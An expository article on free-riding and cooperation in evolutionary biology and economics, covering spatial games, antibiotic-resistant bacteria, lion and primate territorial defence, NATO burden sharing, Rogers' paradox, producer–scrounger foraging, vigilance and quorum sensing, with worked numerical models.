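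Group selection shows the conflict directly. Chuang and colleagues describe their producers as beneficial to the population but at a disadvantage within any single group. The equation shows that, to reverse the outcome, an experimenter must change how much the groups differ or how strongly cooperators increase growth. It also works for any size of difference between the types, whereas Peña and colleagues' result assumes small differences. When the types differ greatly and benefits are curved, predicting the outcome requires knowing how many groups have each number of cooperators, not just the average assortment.

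For the linear game, kin selection and group selection are the same calculation, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience. Kin selection is easier to use when relatedness is known, and group selection is easier when one can count the members of each group. Neither account implies that whatever helps a group will evolve. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* (De Vargas Roditi, Boyle and Xavier, 2013) makes this point about bacteria that swarm together across surfaces.

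### Cooperation in space

Individuals that interact with their neighbours and leave their offspring nearby are grouped with their own kind without having to recognise them. Biologists therefore expected spatial structure to help cooperation. Hauert and Doebeli questioned this in 2004 with simulations in which each individual occupied a site on a grid and played only against its neighbours.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators survived in compact clusters that protected those inside, if the cost of cooperating was low enough. In the snowdrift game, where the best choice is the opposite of what one's neighbours do, cooperators formed thin branches instead. Taylor and Day (2004), in *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, explain that these branches expose their members to exploitation. Cooperators were often rarer than with random partners, and at high costs they died out. According to EvoLudo,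 the result holds for square, triangular and hexagonal grids. Hauert (2005) studied a wider range of games and found that space sometimes helps cooperation in snowdrift-type interactions but often harms it.

Suppose the radio station is worth 200 to each person and costs 160. With random partners, a rare cooperator earns 40 per game while defectors earn almost nothing, so cooperators spread until they make up a third of the population. If one cooperator is instead placed on a square grid of defectors, where everyone plays with four neighbours, it earns 160 in total, but each neighbour earns 200 from playing with it. The cooperator cannot spread because these neighbours are also its rivals for space, so the obstacle is local competition rather than assortment itself.

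Yeast gave the opposite result. Gore reported in *Games microbes play* that spatial structure always helped cooperation in the sucrose experiments, which resemble a snowdrift game. MacLean and colleagues' yeast also had a higher equilibrium share of producers when the types were more separate. This is probably because space changes the payoffs as well as which cells interact. Sugar that drifts away slowly stays within reach of its producer and the producer's offspring for longer, whereas payoffs in the grid games are fixed.

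Shou describes another case in engineered yeast. One strain released lysine and needed adenine, while its partner released adenine and needed lysine. A third, cheating strain used lysine but released no adenine. On a solid surface, the two cooperating strains intermingled and grew into tall mounds, while the cheats stayed apart and grew poorly. Frequent mixing, however, gave the cheats the advantage.

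People often belong to several groups at once, which a grid represents poorly. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) models a population that plays some games in pairs and others in threes. Even with random partners, combining the two can produce a new outcome if returns diminish in one and increase in the other. Suppose r = 2.1 and 90% of games are played in pairs, where the second contribution is worth half as much as the first. In the other 10%, played in threes, each further contribution is worth three times the last. The population then settles at about 9% cooperators if it starts with fewer than 60%, while cooperation takes over if it starts with more.

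Llabrés and colleagues then placed the players in networks. When everyone belonged to the same number of groups, the results were close to those for random partners, a similarity they attribute partly to their rule for how players copy one another. Networks in which a few players belonged to many groups favoured cooperation. When cooperators started as 5% of the population, cooperation took over at a much lower r if they began in the best-connected positions than if they began in the least connected ones.

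## Shared defence in bacteria, animals and military alliances

Shared defence need not depend on differences between groups, because a defender often protects itself better than it protects its neighbours. Dugatkin, Perlin and Atlas (2003) argued in *The Evolution of Group-beneficial Traits in the Absence of Between-group Selection* that in such cases selection within a group can keep a group-beneficial trait at an intermediate frequency, using the example of bacteria that destroy an antibiotic.

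When resistant cells are rare, the drug persists and kills sensitive cells, so resistance spreads even though it slows growth. Once they are common, the drug soon disappears and the sensitive cells grow faster. Suppose that resistant cells grow at a rate of 1, while sensitive cells grow at 1.15 minus the harm from the drug, 0.5(1−x), where x is the resistant fraction. The two types grow equally fast at x = 70%, where the harm is 0.15. Each type gains when it is below its equilibrium share, without any competition between groups. *Cheating on the Edge* (2008), a later paper from the same research group, applied the idea to a simulated grid on which bacteria affect only their nearest neighbours.

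The group tested the argument in 2005 with an engineered strain of *E. coli* whose enzyme destroyed the drug outside the cell. Resistant and sensitive cells coexisted. However, the natural enzyme, β-lactamase, stays mostly in the periplasm, the space between the cell's inner and outer membranes, so it was unclear whether ordinary resistant bacteria would protect sensitive cells enough for the two to coexist.

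### How many resistant cells a culture needs

Yurtsev and colleagues used the natural enzyme. They grew mixtures of resistant and sensitive cells for 23 hours in ampicillin, at fifty times the dose that normally stops sensitive cells from growing. Each day they moved 1% of each culture to fresh liquid with the same dose. The resistant fraction settled at about 25%.

When a culture started with less than 25% resistant cells, those cells took so long to clear the drug that most sensitive cells died, and the resistant fraction jumped past 25% to about 95%. After that, the drug disappeared quickly each day, and the sensitive cells, which grow 15% faster than resistant cells when the drug is absent, gradually recovered. Yurtsev and colleagues expect this overshoot only with drugs that kill bacteria, not with drugs that stop their growth.

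Their measured rates explain where the mixture settles:

1. For about an hour after dilution, cells neither divide nor die, but the resistant ones already break down the drug.
2. Sensitive cells then die at a rate of 2.8 per hour until the drug falls to a harmless level. After that they grow at about 1.27 per hour. Resistant cells grow at 1.1 per hour throughout.
3. At equilibrium, both types must multiply 100-fold each day to make up for the dilution. Resistant cells need ln(100)/1.1, or about 4.2 hours of growth.
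4. Without the drug, sensitive cells would double relative to resistant ones in that time. About ten minutes of killing cancels this advantage, because (1.27 − 1.1) × 4.2/(1.27 + 2.8) is about 0.17 hours.

The population is therefore at equilibrium when its resistant cells clear the drug about 70 minutes after dilution. Twice as much drug requires about twice as many resistant cells to clear it in the same time. The number required does not depend on how many sensitive cells are present, so the resistant *fraction* is roughly proportional to

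antibiotic concentration / starting cell density.

Doubling the dose would raise the resistant fraction from 25% to about 50%, and doubling the density would lower it to about 12%. Yurtsev and colleagues confirmed the pattern at four starting densities. The equilibrium number of resistant cells also rose with the dose over a hundredfold range.

The same calculation shows why the growth disadvantage of resistant cells has little effect on their share of the population. If that disadvantage doubled, the drug would have to kill sensitive cells for about 20 minutes to cancel it, so resistant cells would have about 80 minutes to clear the drug instead of 70. The resistant fraction would fall only from 25% to about 21%. In the simpler example with a fixed harm of 0.5(1−x), doubling the disadvantage lowers the fraction from 70% to 40%. The fraction changes less in the real mixture because the drug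 kills much faster than the growth difference accumulates.

Doctors often combine these antibiotics with an inhibitor that blocks β-lactamase. A high enough dose of the inhibitor stops the whole population from growing. At lower doses, resistant cells survive but clear the antibiotic more slowly, so it takes more of them to clear it in time. Yurtsev and colleagues found that the resistant fraction rose with the dose of the inhibitor tazobactam, in some cases until every cell was resistant. A treatment that weakens the shared part of the defence can favour the cells that provide it.

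### How far bacteria share the enzyme's protection

Other researchers had found that inhibitors could reduce resistance. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Private benefit of β-lactamase dictates selection dynamics of combination antibiotic treatment*, explained the conflicting results by distinguishing the protection a resistant cell keeps for itself from the protection it shares.

Let g be the growth rate of sensitive cells without the drug, and l the rate at which the drug makes them burst. Resistance multiplies growth by α and bursting by β, both of which lie between 0 and 1. Sensitive cells then have a net growth rate of g − l, and resistant cells have αg − βl. The resistant fraction rises when

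(1−β)l > (1−α)g.

The left side is the benefit a resistant cell keeps, and the right side is its cost. This is the retained-share condition, εb > c, in different symbols. If resistance slows growth by 10% and prevents 60% of deaths, resistant cells become more common as long as l is more than one sixth of g. The shared benefit does not appear in the condition because clearing the drug lowers l for all cells. It still affects the outcome, because sensitive cells gain the advantage once l falls far enough.

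An inhibitor can shift the balance towards either resistant or sensitive cells. It slows the removal of the drug, which keeps l high and favours resistant cells. If it enters those cells, it also weakens their private protection, which raises β and favours sensitive cells.

To test this, Ma and colleagues compared the ordinary enzyme with a version that stays deep inside the cell until the cell bursts. The altered enzyme protects its producer less, so more of its benefit is public. They mixed each resistant strain with an equal number of sensitive cells and treated the mixtures with amoxicillin and one of three inhibitors. After a day, the fraction of resistant cells was consistently lower with the altered enzyme, although it still rose with the inhibitor dose in most cases.

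They also measured the growth of 311 bacterial samples from patients and estimated that about 80% had a high private benefit. In mixtures with sensitive bacteria, inhibitors generally raised the resistant fraction if the private benefit was high and lowered it if the benefit was low. However, the patients' bacteria generally outgrew the sensitive laboratory strain, so the researchers slowed them with a second antibiotic. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the role of private protection than for how much resistance disadvantages bacteria in an infection.

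Protection also depends on the surroundings. Randall and Griffin describe an experiment by Frost and colleagues in which resistant *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* cells protected sensitive ones on agar plates but not in liquid. *E. coli* cells protect their neighbours better when they carry the resistance gene on a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that a cell may hold in many copies) than when they carry it on the chromosome. Resistant bacteria can also protect other species. In one patient with a throat infection, enzyme from resistant *Haemophilus influenzae* shielded group A *Streptococcus* from amoxicillin, and the treatment failed. This case shows that free-riding on resistance can matter in medicine, but it does not show that resistant and sensitive bacteria reach a stable mixture in the body.

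### Do lagging lionesses free-ride?

The females of a lion pride defend a territory that all of them use. Driving out intruders is dangerous, and some females let others go first. Grinnell (2002), in *Modes of Cooperation during Territorial Defense by African Lions*, describes an influential 1995 study of this behaviour by Robert Heinsohn and Craig Packer. Over two years, they played eight prides recordings of unfamiliar females roaring, using a hidden loudspeaker usually 200 metres away. Some females consistently led the approach, and others consistently lagged behind.

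Heinsohn and Packer then compared how six leaders behaved with different companions. The averages were:

| | With another leader | With a laggard |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader's time to cover the first 100 metres** | 110 seconds | 192 seconds |
| **Companion's delay at that point** | 10 seconds | 72 seconds |
| **Leader's glances back** | 1.0 | 4.3 |

Leaders seemed to know which companions were unreliable, but they went ahead anyway. They did not punish laggards by refusing to approach without them.

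Of the 12 laggards that Heinsohn and Packer studied, three lagged least when the pride most needed help, three lagged most at such times, and six behaved the same whatever the odds. The label "free-rider" best fits the three that held back most when help was most needed, and it least fits the three that came forward then.

Heinsohn and Packer concluded that lionesses that lead gain no benefit from leading and give laggards a chance to free-ride. Several findings support this. Lionesses have no dominance hierarchy, all have equal access to the territory, and males do not prefer particular females. Leaders are no larger than laggards, so size does not make fighting safer for them. There is also no evidence that laggards compensate by leading in hunting.

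Researchers have seen too few real fights to measure how much risk a laggard avoids. Laggards may also contribute more than their late arrival suggests. In three trials, a leader and a laggard approached recordings of three intruders, whereas two of three lone females did not approach. Laggards probably do part of the work and leave the most dangerous part to others, but no one has shown that more of their cubs survive as a result.

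Leaders may tolerate laggards because the whole pride loses its territory if too few females lead, and because pride-mates are close relatives. As in a snowdrift game, lagging should therefore benefit a female most when few others do it. Females seem to become leaders or laggards by the age of eight months and remain so, which means a pride could contain a lasting mixture of the two. No one has tested whether selection maintains this mixture.

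Male lions have more to lose. They form coalitions that compete for access to prides, and a typical coalition holds one for less than three years. In the long-term records that Grinnell reports, one of 29 single males gained residence in a pride, compared with 13 of 26 pairs and 16 of 20 coalitions of four or more. A male that lets his companion die may therefore lose his only chance to breed. In playback experiments, resident males approached every time the two sides were similar in number, whether or not the companions were related. Some males consistently lagged behind, but their cooperation is closer to by-product mutualism than to a prisoner's dilemma, because each male needs his companions.

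### Primates with undefended territories

Many primates share much of their range with neighbouring groups even where they could apparently defend it. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (2022) describes a group's territory as a public good. Across species, larger groups overlap more with their neighbours. The overlap is about twice as great in groups with several adults of both sexes as in groups with only one adult of either sex.

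Willems and van Schaik (2015), in *Collective action and the intensity of between-group competition in nonhuman primates*, compared 138 primate species to find out whether free-riding could explain weak defence. They could not observe free-riders in so many species, so they used long-distance calls as an indicator. In 76 species, groups advertise their territory with these calls, often at dawn. The researchers took the absence of calling in the other 62 as a sign that group members fail to act together.

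| Average | Species that call | Species that do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of range that overlaps with other groups** | 25% | 54% |
| **Group size** | 8 | 40 |
| **Adults of the larger sex per group** | 1.6 | 5.2 |

Calling and silent species did not differ significantly in how easily they could patrol their ranges, or in how much of their diet was leaves, which are usually too widespread to be worth defending. This counts against the idea that silent species have less to gain from a territory. Aggressive encounters between groups were also over 60% more frequent in calling species, after adjustment for group size, movement and overlap.

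The results were similar when Willems and van Schaik limited the comparison to species in which several members of the larger sex sometimes fight together. This restriction addressed the possibility that some of the calling species had avoided the problem only because a single male defended the territory for his own benefit. Species typically defended their territories successfully if their members help raise one another's young, if the larger sex stays in the group of its birth, or if their groups are small. Relatedness can explain the first two patterns, and a large private stake in the territory can explain the third.

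The study still infers free-riding from silence, without showing who holds back or whether those individuals do better than their companions. Other evidence on what determines defence is mixed. *Ranging and territoriality in African Apes* (Surbeck, Supple and colleagues, 2026) found that chimpanzee and bonobo ranges are about equally easy to defend, though only chimpanzees are intensely territorial. Ease of defence therefore cannot fully explain territoriality, but this does not show that free-riding explains the rest.

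Participation can also change with the stakes. Female colobus monkeys free-rode less as their growing population increased competition between groups, according to a 2024 study by Arseneau-Robar, Teichroeb and colleagues. Larger groups usually win conflicts, but they may spread out more and lose to smaller groups that stay together, according to *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* (2026).

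### Who pays for NATO?

Each country in an alliance chooses how much to spend on defence, and can rely on its allies' forces because they have promised to defend it. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser treated this protection as a public good and applied Olson's idea that the small "exploit" the great. They predicted that larger members, which have more to protect, would spend a greater share of their income on defence, and NATO figures for 1964 supported this prediction.

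Other economists, notably Todd Sandler, replied that military spending yields *joint products*, meaning several benefits at once. A nuclear deterrent may protect every ally, but troops on one border cannot guard another at the same time. Some spending serves only national aims, as when Portugal fought to keep its African colonies in the 1960s. An ally's budget does not provide these private benefits, so each country has a reason to pay for its own.

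Suppose that a country with income Y spends q on defence, its alliance spends a total of Q, and its benefit is

0.04Y[(1−p)ln Q + p ln q],

where p is the private share of the benefit. Each country increases its spending until another unit is worth only what it costs. For one country with an income of 100 and another with 25, the results are:

| Private share, p | Larger country's spending, as a share of income | Smaller country's spending, as a share of income |
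|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% |

If defence is purely public, the smaller country free-rides completely. As the private share grows, the difference in burden shrinks and then disappears. The joint-product model therefore predicts a weaker link between size and burden when each country spends more on forces that mainly protect itself. Sandler and John Forbes reported in 1980 that the link had weakened after NATO began to rely more on conventional forces in the late 1960s.

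The latest figures also fit poorly with a simple rule that larger members bear more of the burden. At their 2025 summit in The Hague, NATO members agreed to spend 5% of gross domestic product by 2035, with 3.5% for core defence, such as troops and weapons, and 1.5% for related needs, such as cyber security and roads that can carry military vehicles. According to NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026), five members should reach the 3.5% target in 2026, and 17 should reach the 1.5% target. News.at's *Fünf NATO-Mitgliedstaaten erreichen 2026 Fünf-Prozent-Ziel* (2026) lists the five as Estonia, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland.

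None of the five is among the alliance's largest economies, and the three Baltic states are among its smallest. In the 2025 figures, Poland spent 4.3% of GDP and Lithuania 4%, while Canada and Spain, with much larger economies, spent 2%. But Albania, one of the poorest members, also spent 2%, so the old pattern has not simply reversed. The Atlantic Council's *NATO defense spending tracker* (2025) also shows that Norway has overtaken the United States in defence spending per person.

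Location seems to matter more than size at the top of the list. Poland and the Baltic states border Russia or its ally Belarus, so their forces bring them an immediate private benefit, though they also protect the countries behind them. Greece has long armed itself partly against Turkey, another NATO member, and that part of its spending contributes little to the alliance.

The United States still accounts for a larger share of NATO members' defence spending than of their combined GDP. The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025* gives these shares as 60% and 52%. Since the alliance spent 2.77% of its GDP on defence in 2025, the United States spent about 3.2% and the other members together about 2.3%. However, the comparison overstates what the United States pays for Europe's defence, because American forces also serve interests in Asia and elsewhere.

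The burden of defence spending is shifting towards European members and Canada. According to Tu.no's *Rapport* (2026), they expect to spend $634 billion in 2026, 11% more than in 2025, after a 19% rise the year before. The United States expects to spend $850 billion, about 57% of the total.

Both models can explain this increase. A greater threat from Russia raises the private value of each country's forces. Doubts about American protection have the same effect in Olson and Zeckhauser's model, because countries that expect less from an ally have more reason to pay for their own defence. The agreed targets are a third influence, which neither model includes because both assume that countries choose their budgets independently. The exceptions show that size alone does not explain the burden, but figures for a few countries cannot show how much of the old correlation remains across all 32 members.

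### What defenders share and what they keep

| | Resistant bacteria | Lionesses | NATO members |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared benefit** | Removal of the drug | A territory | Deterrence of attack |
| **Benefit kept by contributors** | Protection inside the cell | None known beyond their share of the territory | Defence of their own borders and other national aims |
| **What sets the level of contribution** | The drug dose, cell density and how well the enzyme works | Unknown; perhaps how many leaders the pride needs | Income, threats, private benefits and agreed targets |

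A private benefit keeps resistant bacteria from disappearing when sensitive cells exploit them, and gives small countries a reason to spend on defence even when a large ally protects them. Lionesses that lead have no known private benefit, so their behaviour depends more on what they would lose if nobody led.

The evidence for an equilibrium is also much stronger for bacteria. Yurtsev and colleagues started cultures with more or less than 25% resistant cells and watched them return to that level. A similar test in lions would follow prides that have lost a leader, to see whether laggards start to lead or the pride loses territory to its neighbours.

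## Information that others can use for free

Information, unlike troops on a border, can help any number of users at once. Acquiring it, for example by trial and error or by watching for predators, takes effort or involves risk, and sometimes passing it on does too. Once someone has it, others can often get it just by looking or listening.

Some information loses value as more people use it. Directions to a berry bush are worth little to the tenth visitor, although a way of making bows works equally well however many hunters adopt it. Information can also go out of date, or disappear when the people who hold it die. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, describe how the Polar Inuit of Greenland lost the ability to make kayaks and bows after an epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed the older people who knew how. The survivors remembered these tools but could not recreate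 them, and went without them until other Inuit arrived in about 1862.

### Rogers' paradox

*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) showed that easy copying need not benefit a species. In Rogers' model, the right behaviour brings a benefit b. Individual learners lose c in finding it, so their net benefit is always b − c. Copiers avoid this loss by adopting the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation.

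In each generation, a disturbance occurs with probability u and puts the environment at random into one of two states. A behaviour learned before the disturbance is as likely to do harm as good afterwards, so it is worth nothing on average. With u = 0.1, a disturbance occurs on average once in ten generations, and the environment changes once in 20, because half of the disturbances leave it in the same state.

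Let x be the fraction of individual learners and V the average payoff to a copier. A copied behaviour keeps its value if no disturbance has intervened. It was worth b to the previous generation if it came from a learner, and V on average if it came from another copier. So

V = (1−u)[xb + (1−x)V], which gives V = (1−u)xb/[u + (1−u)x].

Copiers and learners do equally well when V = b − c, and solving for x gives

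x* = u(b−c)/[(1−u)c].

With u = 0.1, learners settle at 26% and copiers at 74% if c/b is 0.3. If learning is cheaper, with c/b at 0.2, copiers settle at 56%. They cannot spread at all if c/b is below u. For b = 10 and c = 3, the payoffs are:

| Copiers in the population | Very few | 25% | 50% | 74% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff to a copier** | 9 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 7 | 4.7 |
| **Payoff to a learner** | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
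| **Average payoff** | 7 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 7 | 5.0 |

Average earnings would be highest, at about 7.6, if slightly under half the population copied. But copiers then earn more than learners, so they keep spreading until their advantage is gone. At that point everyone earns 7, the same as in a population without copiers. This result is known as Rogers' paradox.

Learners earn 7 in every column, so copiers take nothing from them. Copiers do reduce one another's payoffs, because the more copiers there are, the longer it has been since someone checked a behaviour against the world. Learners gain more from learning than it costs them, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and learning is not cooperation by West and Griffin's definition. Copiers are still free-riders, because they use information that others incurred a cost to learn.

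Some psychologists have argued that copying helps a species adapt because it spreads the effort of a discovery over everyone who uses it. Boyd and colleagues reply that this argument leaves out how copying changes what there is to copy. They add that realistic levels of relatedness between copiers and the individuals they copy make little difference to the result. Rogers concluded that the usefulness of human culture must come from something other than the effort that copying saves.

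### Copying selectively

In the table, the payoff to a learner never rises. Copying can make a whole population better off if it makes learning easier or more accurate. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1995 that this happens when individuals learn for themselves if the evidence is clear and copy otherwise.

Suppose that learning lowers an individual's payoff by 1 in half of all situations and by 5 in the other half, an average of 3 as before. If everyone learns in the first kind of situation and copies in the second, half the population learns in each generation. Learners then receive 9 and copiers 8.2, for an average payoff of about 8.6. Nobody gains by changing, because copying in the first kind of situation would yield only 8.2 and learning in the second only 5.

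Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a different rule, which is to copy first and learn individually only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. In this example, checking a copied behaviour subtracts 1 from the payoff and, to keep the arithmetic simple, a disturbance always makes old behaviour useless, instead of useless only on average. If m is the chance that a copied behaviour is out of date, a critical copier earns 10 − 1 − 3m and a plain copier earns 10(1−m). The two do equally well when m is 1/7. The population is then one third plain copiers and two thirds critical ones, and everyone earns about 8.6. Individual learners, who still earn 7, die out.

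Plain copiers survive in this mixture because checking also helps others by keeping outdated behaviour from spreading. If checking costs less than 0.7, everyone does it, leaving no free-riders. If it costs more than 2.1, critical copiers cannot outdo individual learners, and the paradox returns. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) derives a similar stable mixture for people who either trust a language model's answers or check them. Enquist and colleagues found that critical copying is evolutionarily stable unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very often, or copying costs much more than learning alone.

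However, selective copying does not always outcompete plain copying. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid. Plain copying sometimes spread even though it lowered average fitness below that of a population of individual learners. Critical copying could prevent this loss, but under some conditions plain copiers outcompeted critical copiers.

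People may also improve what they copy. Boyd and colleagues describe how a Greenland hunter, Jens Reimer, tried in 1824 to steady his kayak for shooting by fixing a wooden plate to the stern, like a ship's rudder. It worked badly. Younger hunters made cruder copies and, out of embarrassment, hid them below the waterline, where they turned out to work well. Over the next 50 years, further small changes produced the modern kayak keel. These copiers added information, so they were not pure free-riders like those in Rogers' model.

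### When followers eat what finders find

Rogers assumed that a behaviour is worth the same however many others adopt it, and warned that this is rarely true of social behaviour. The assumption also fails when information leads to food. In the producer–scrounger game, each member of a foraging group either searches for food (a producer) or watches for others to find food and joins them (a scrounger). Scroungers learn the food's location for free, but the food is rival, so whatever one forager eats leaves less for the others.

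Suppose that a finder eats a share ε of each patch before the scroungers arrive, and then splits the rest equally with all of them. In a group of N with a fraction x of producers, the two types do equally well when

x = ε + 1/N.

In a group of ten where finders keep the first 20% of each patch of food, three members search and seven scrounge. Each finder gets that 20%, plus another 10% when it splits the rest equally with the seven scroungers. Each scrounger gets 10% from each of the three finders, so everyone ends up with 30% of a patch. If all ten had searched, each would have had a whole patch. Unlike Rogers' copiers, scroungers leave the whole group worse off than it would be without them. The loss is smaller if food is so scarce that three searchers would find nearly all of it.

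If finders keep 40% instead of 20%, half of the group searches. Making searching harder works like reducing the finder's share. When experimenters did this to captive spice finches, the birds searched less and scrounged more. They adjusted within their lifetimes, so the equilibrium does not depend on natural selection between fixed types. *Experimental evidence that group foragers can converge on predicted producer–scrounger equilibria* (Mottley and Giraldeau, 2000) reports that flocks can reach the mixture of searching and scrounging that the game predicts.

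*Vultures acquire information on carcass location from scavenging eagles* models two species that compete for carcasses. A larger finder's share again means fewer scroungers, but the stronger species can take food by force, so it needs this share less and is more likely to give it up to follow others. The ease of finding food cancels out of the simple formula because it helps finders and scroungers equally. In the more detailed model of *Information use and resource competition*, however, scrounging becomes less common when food is easier to find, provided that no animal can monopolise the food.

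*Stable producer–scrounger dynamics in wild birds* (Aplin and Morand-Ferron, 2017) followed five subpopulations of great tits at feeders that the birds had to learn to open. Within four weeks the birds had divided into producers and scroungers, and individuals kept to their roles over three years. Larger and denser subpopulations had proportionally more scroungers, which is consistent with the 1/N in the formula. But birds that arrived late or learned slowly were more likely to scrounge, so some may have scrounged because they were poor at producing, not because the two roles were equally beneficial.

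### Warnings that may protect the sender

Watching for danger takes effort, and calling out a warning can add risk by drawing the predator's attention. Paul Sherman's studies of Belding's ground squirrels show that this risk depends on the predator. Squirrels that called at coyotes and other ground predators put themselves at greater risk, and females with close relatives nearby called more than those without. Hawks, however, caught callers less often than silent squirrels. Calls at ground predators fit Hamilton's rule, while calls at hawks are closer to by-product mutualism.

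While other meerkats dig for food with their heads down, one climbs to a raised spot and watches for predators. Biologists had explained this guarding as help for relatives or as a favour that others would return. Later models suggested that guarding may be an animal's best choice for itself once it has eaten enough, if no other animal is on guard.

Clutton-Brock and colleagues tested this idea in 1999 with wild meerkats in southern Africa. Guards used safe sites, and solitary meerkats also spent part of their time on guard. Individuals seldom took two turns in a row, but the group followed no regular rota. When the researchers gave some meerkats extra food, they guarded more and returned to guard duty sooner.

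The solitary guards are the strongest evidence for a private benefit, since they had no one else to warn. The feeding experiment is less decisive, because a well-fed animal loses little by not foraging and so should guard more whether guarding benefits itself or its relatives.

If guarding benefits the guard, the prisoner's dilemma disappears, but a free-rider problem can remain. A second guard adds little, so the meerkats face a volunteer's dilemma. Hunger helps determine which one guards first, because the best-fed animal has the least to lose. There may still be too little guarding, because a guard that benefits only from its own safety should come down when feeding becomes better for it, even if the rest of the group would gain more from a longer watch.

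### Looking up less in a larger group

Many birds and mammals without special lookouts raise their heads from time to time while feeding, usually less often in larger groups. This decline suggests free-riding on the vigilance of others, but a simple model shows why the decline alone does not prove it.

Suppose that a predator attacks a group of N once. If at least one animal is looking, all escape, and otherwise the predator catches one at random. Escaping is worth b to an animal that the predator would have caught, and looking all the time costs c in lost food. If each animal looks for a fraction v of the time, independently of the others, then no member gains by looking more or less when

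(b/N)(1−v)^(N−1) = c.

The N appears because the victim is the animal itself in only one case out of N. For the group as a whole every victim counts, so the best level of vigilance satisfies b(1−v)^(N−1) = c. With b = 50 and c = 1, the results are:

| Group size | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time each animal looks, if best for the group** | 62% | 35% | 19% |
| **Time each animal looks, if best for itself** | 44% | 16% | 5% |
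| **Time nobody looks, if best for the group** | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| **Time nobody looks, if best for itself** | 6% | 17% | 38% |

Each animal's vigilance falls as the group grows, even if every animal does what is best for the group, because each can look up less often and the group will still be watched. Free-riding makes the fall steeper. To detect free-riding, researchers need to know how often no animal is looking up, how much food an animal misses by looking up, and who benefits when it does. If the animal that sees the predator escapes first, part of the benefit is private, and selfish animals will look up more than the table suggests.

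### Bacteria that count by signalling

In *quorum sensing*, many bacteria release small signal molecules and change their behaviour when the concentration around them is high enough. *Collective sensing and collective responses in quorum-sensing bacteria* (Popat, Cornforth and colleagues, 2015) reviews what this concentration indicates about a cell's surroundings. The classical answer is population density, since more cells release more signal. But signal also builds up when little of it washes away, so a cell in a dense population in flowing water may encounter the same concentration as one in a sparse population in still water.

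It may not always matter whether a signal builds up because neighbours add to it or because it does not drift off. Secreted enzymes are most useful under both conditions, so a signal that takes little energy to make can test whether enzymes that take more energy are worth secreting. In the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, genes for secreted proteins make up about 1.4% of the genome but 6.1% of the genes that quorum sensing controls. The bacterium can also distinguish the two conditions to some extent by using two signals that decay at different rates.

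Every cell that releases signal adds to a shared estimate of population density, which any nearby cell can use. A cell that releases no signal can therefore use the estimate without contributing to it. But such cells also make the estimate less accurate. If half of the cells released no signal, the population would have to be about twice as dense to reach the same signal concentration.

In 2007, Diggle and colleagues used *P. aeruginosa* to test whether free-riders could exploit this system. They grew the bacteria on protein, which cells can use only after secreted enzymes digest it. One mutant made no signal but still responded to it. Another, the "signal-blind" mutant, did not respond and so contributed little enzyme. Both mutants grew worse than ordinary bacteria when alone, but could spread when mixed with them. High relatedness favoured the ordinary bacteria, as Hamilton's rule predicts.

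### Free-riding on the signal and on the action

The silent mutant saves the resources needed for signalling but makes enzymes like every other cell, while the signal-blind mutant mainly saves the resources needed for enzymes. Both kinds of free-riding are possible because the bacterial signal triggers the production of enzymes, which are themselves a public good, and a remedy for one kind may do nothing about the other. A meerkat that hears an alarm runs for its own safety, so others can free-ride only on the watching and calling.

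Souza, Irie and Eda (2022) show this in *Black Queen Hypothesis, partial privatization, and quorum sensing evolution*, using a model of four strains, which make the signal, the good, both or neither. Producers keep part of the good's benefit for themselves. Suppose that, for each unit of production, this private benefit is worth 0.3, the good costs 0.2 and the signal costs 0.05. Leaving aside the benefit that all cells share, a strain that makes both has a net gain of 0.05, and a strain that makes neither gains nothing. If only these two strains compete, signalling survives. But a strain that makes only the good has a net gain of 0.1, because it keeps the same private benefit without the cost of the signal. When all four strains are present, this strain takes over and signalling disappears.

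The benefit a cell keeps therefore protects the action, but in this model it can sustain signalling only if signalling doesn't reduce the cell's fitness, as may have been the case when signals were still waste products. If signalling reduces fitness only slightly, silent cells still take over, but more slowly. This result assumes a well-mixed population and benefits that increase linearly, so relatedness or nonlinear benefits could change it.

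Experiments in *P. aeruginosa* support this. Quorum sensing also switches on an enzyme that digests the nutrient adenosine inside the cell, so only the cell that makes the enzyme benefits. Signal-blind mutants lose this private food source, and ordinary bacteria compete better against them when adenosine makes up more of the diet. Silent mutants can still respond to their neighbours' signal, so they can use adenosine, and they outcompeted ordinary bacteria in well-mixed cultures.

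Free-riding could make it harder for bacteria to evolve resistance to some drugs. If a drug disables a product the cells share, a resistant mutant that restores it bears the full burden while its neighbours take much of the benefit. Popat and colleagues describe a 12-day experiment in which *P. aeruginosa* quickly evolved resistance to ordinary antibiotics, but did not improve its growth under a drug that disabled a secreted product.

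A cell can also exploit others by signalling too much. If its neighbours make enzymes in response to signal, extra signal may induce them to make more, or to start earlier, while the signaller makes few. In a model by Sam Brown and Rufus Johnstone, summarised by Popat and colleagues, cells therefore signal most at intermediate relatedness. Close relatives need only a little signal to coordinate, and unrelated cells respond too weakly for manipulation to benefit the signaller. Evolution experiments have produced strains that may signal in this way, but when Popat and colleagues wrote, nobody had tested how far selection favours such manipulation.

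## Experiments with people, with and without exit and punishment

Economists study free-riding by having people play the linear public goods game for money. Each member of a group divides tokens between a private account and a group account. Each token in the group account pays every member the marginal return, r/N. This return is below 1, so anyone who cares only about money should contribute nothing. Repeating the game for a known number of rounds does not change the prediction. Nobody gains by contributing in the last round, so nobody has a reason to build goodwill in the round before, and the same reasoning extends back to the first.

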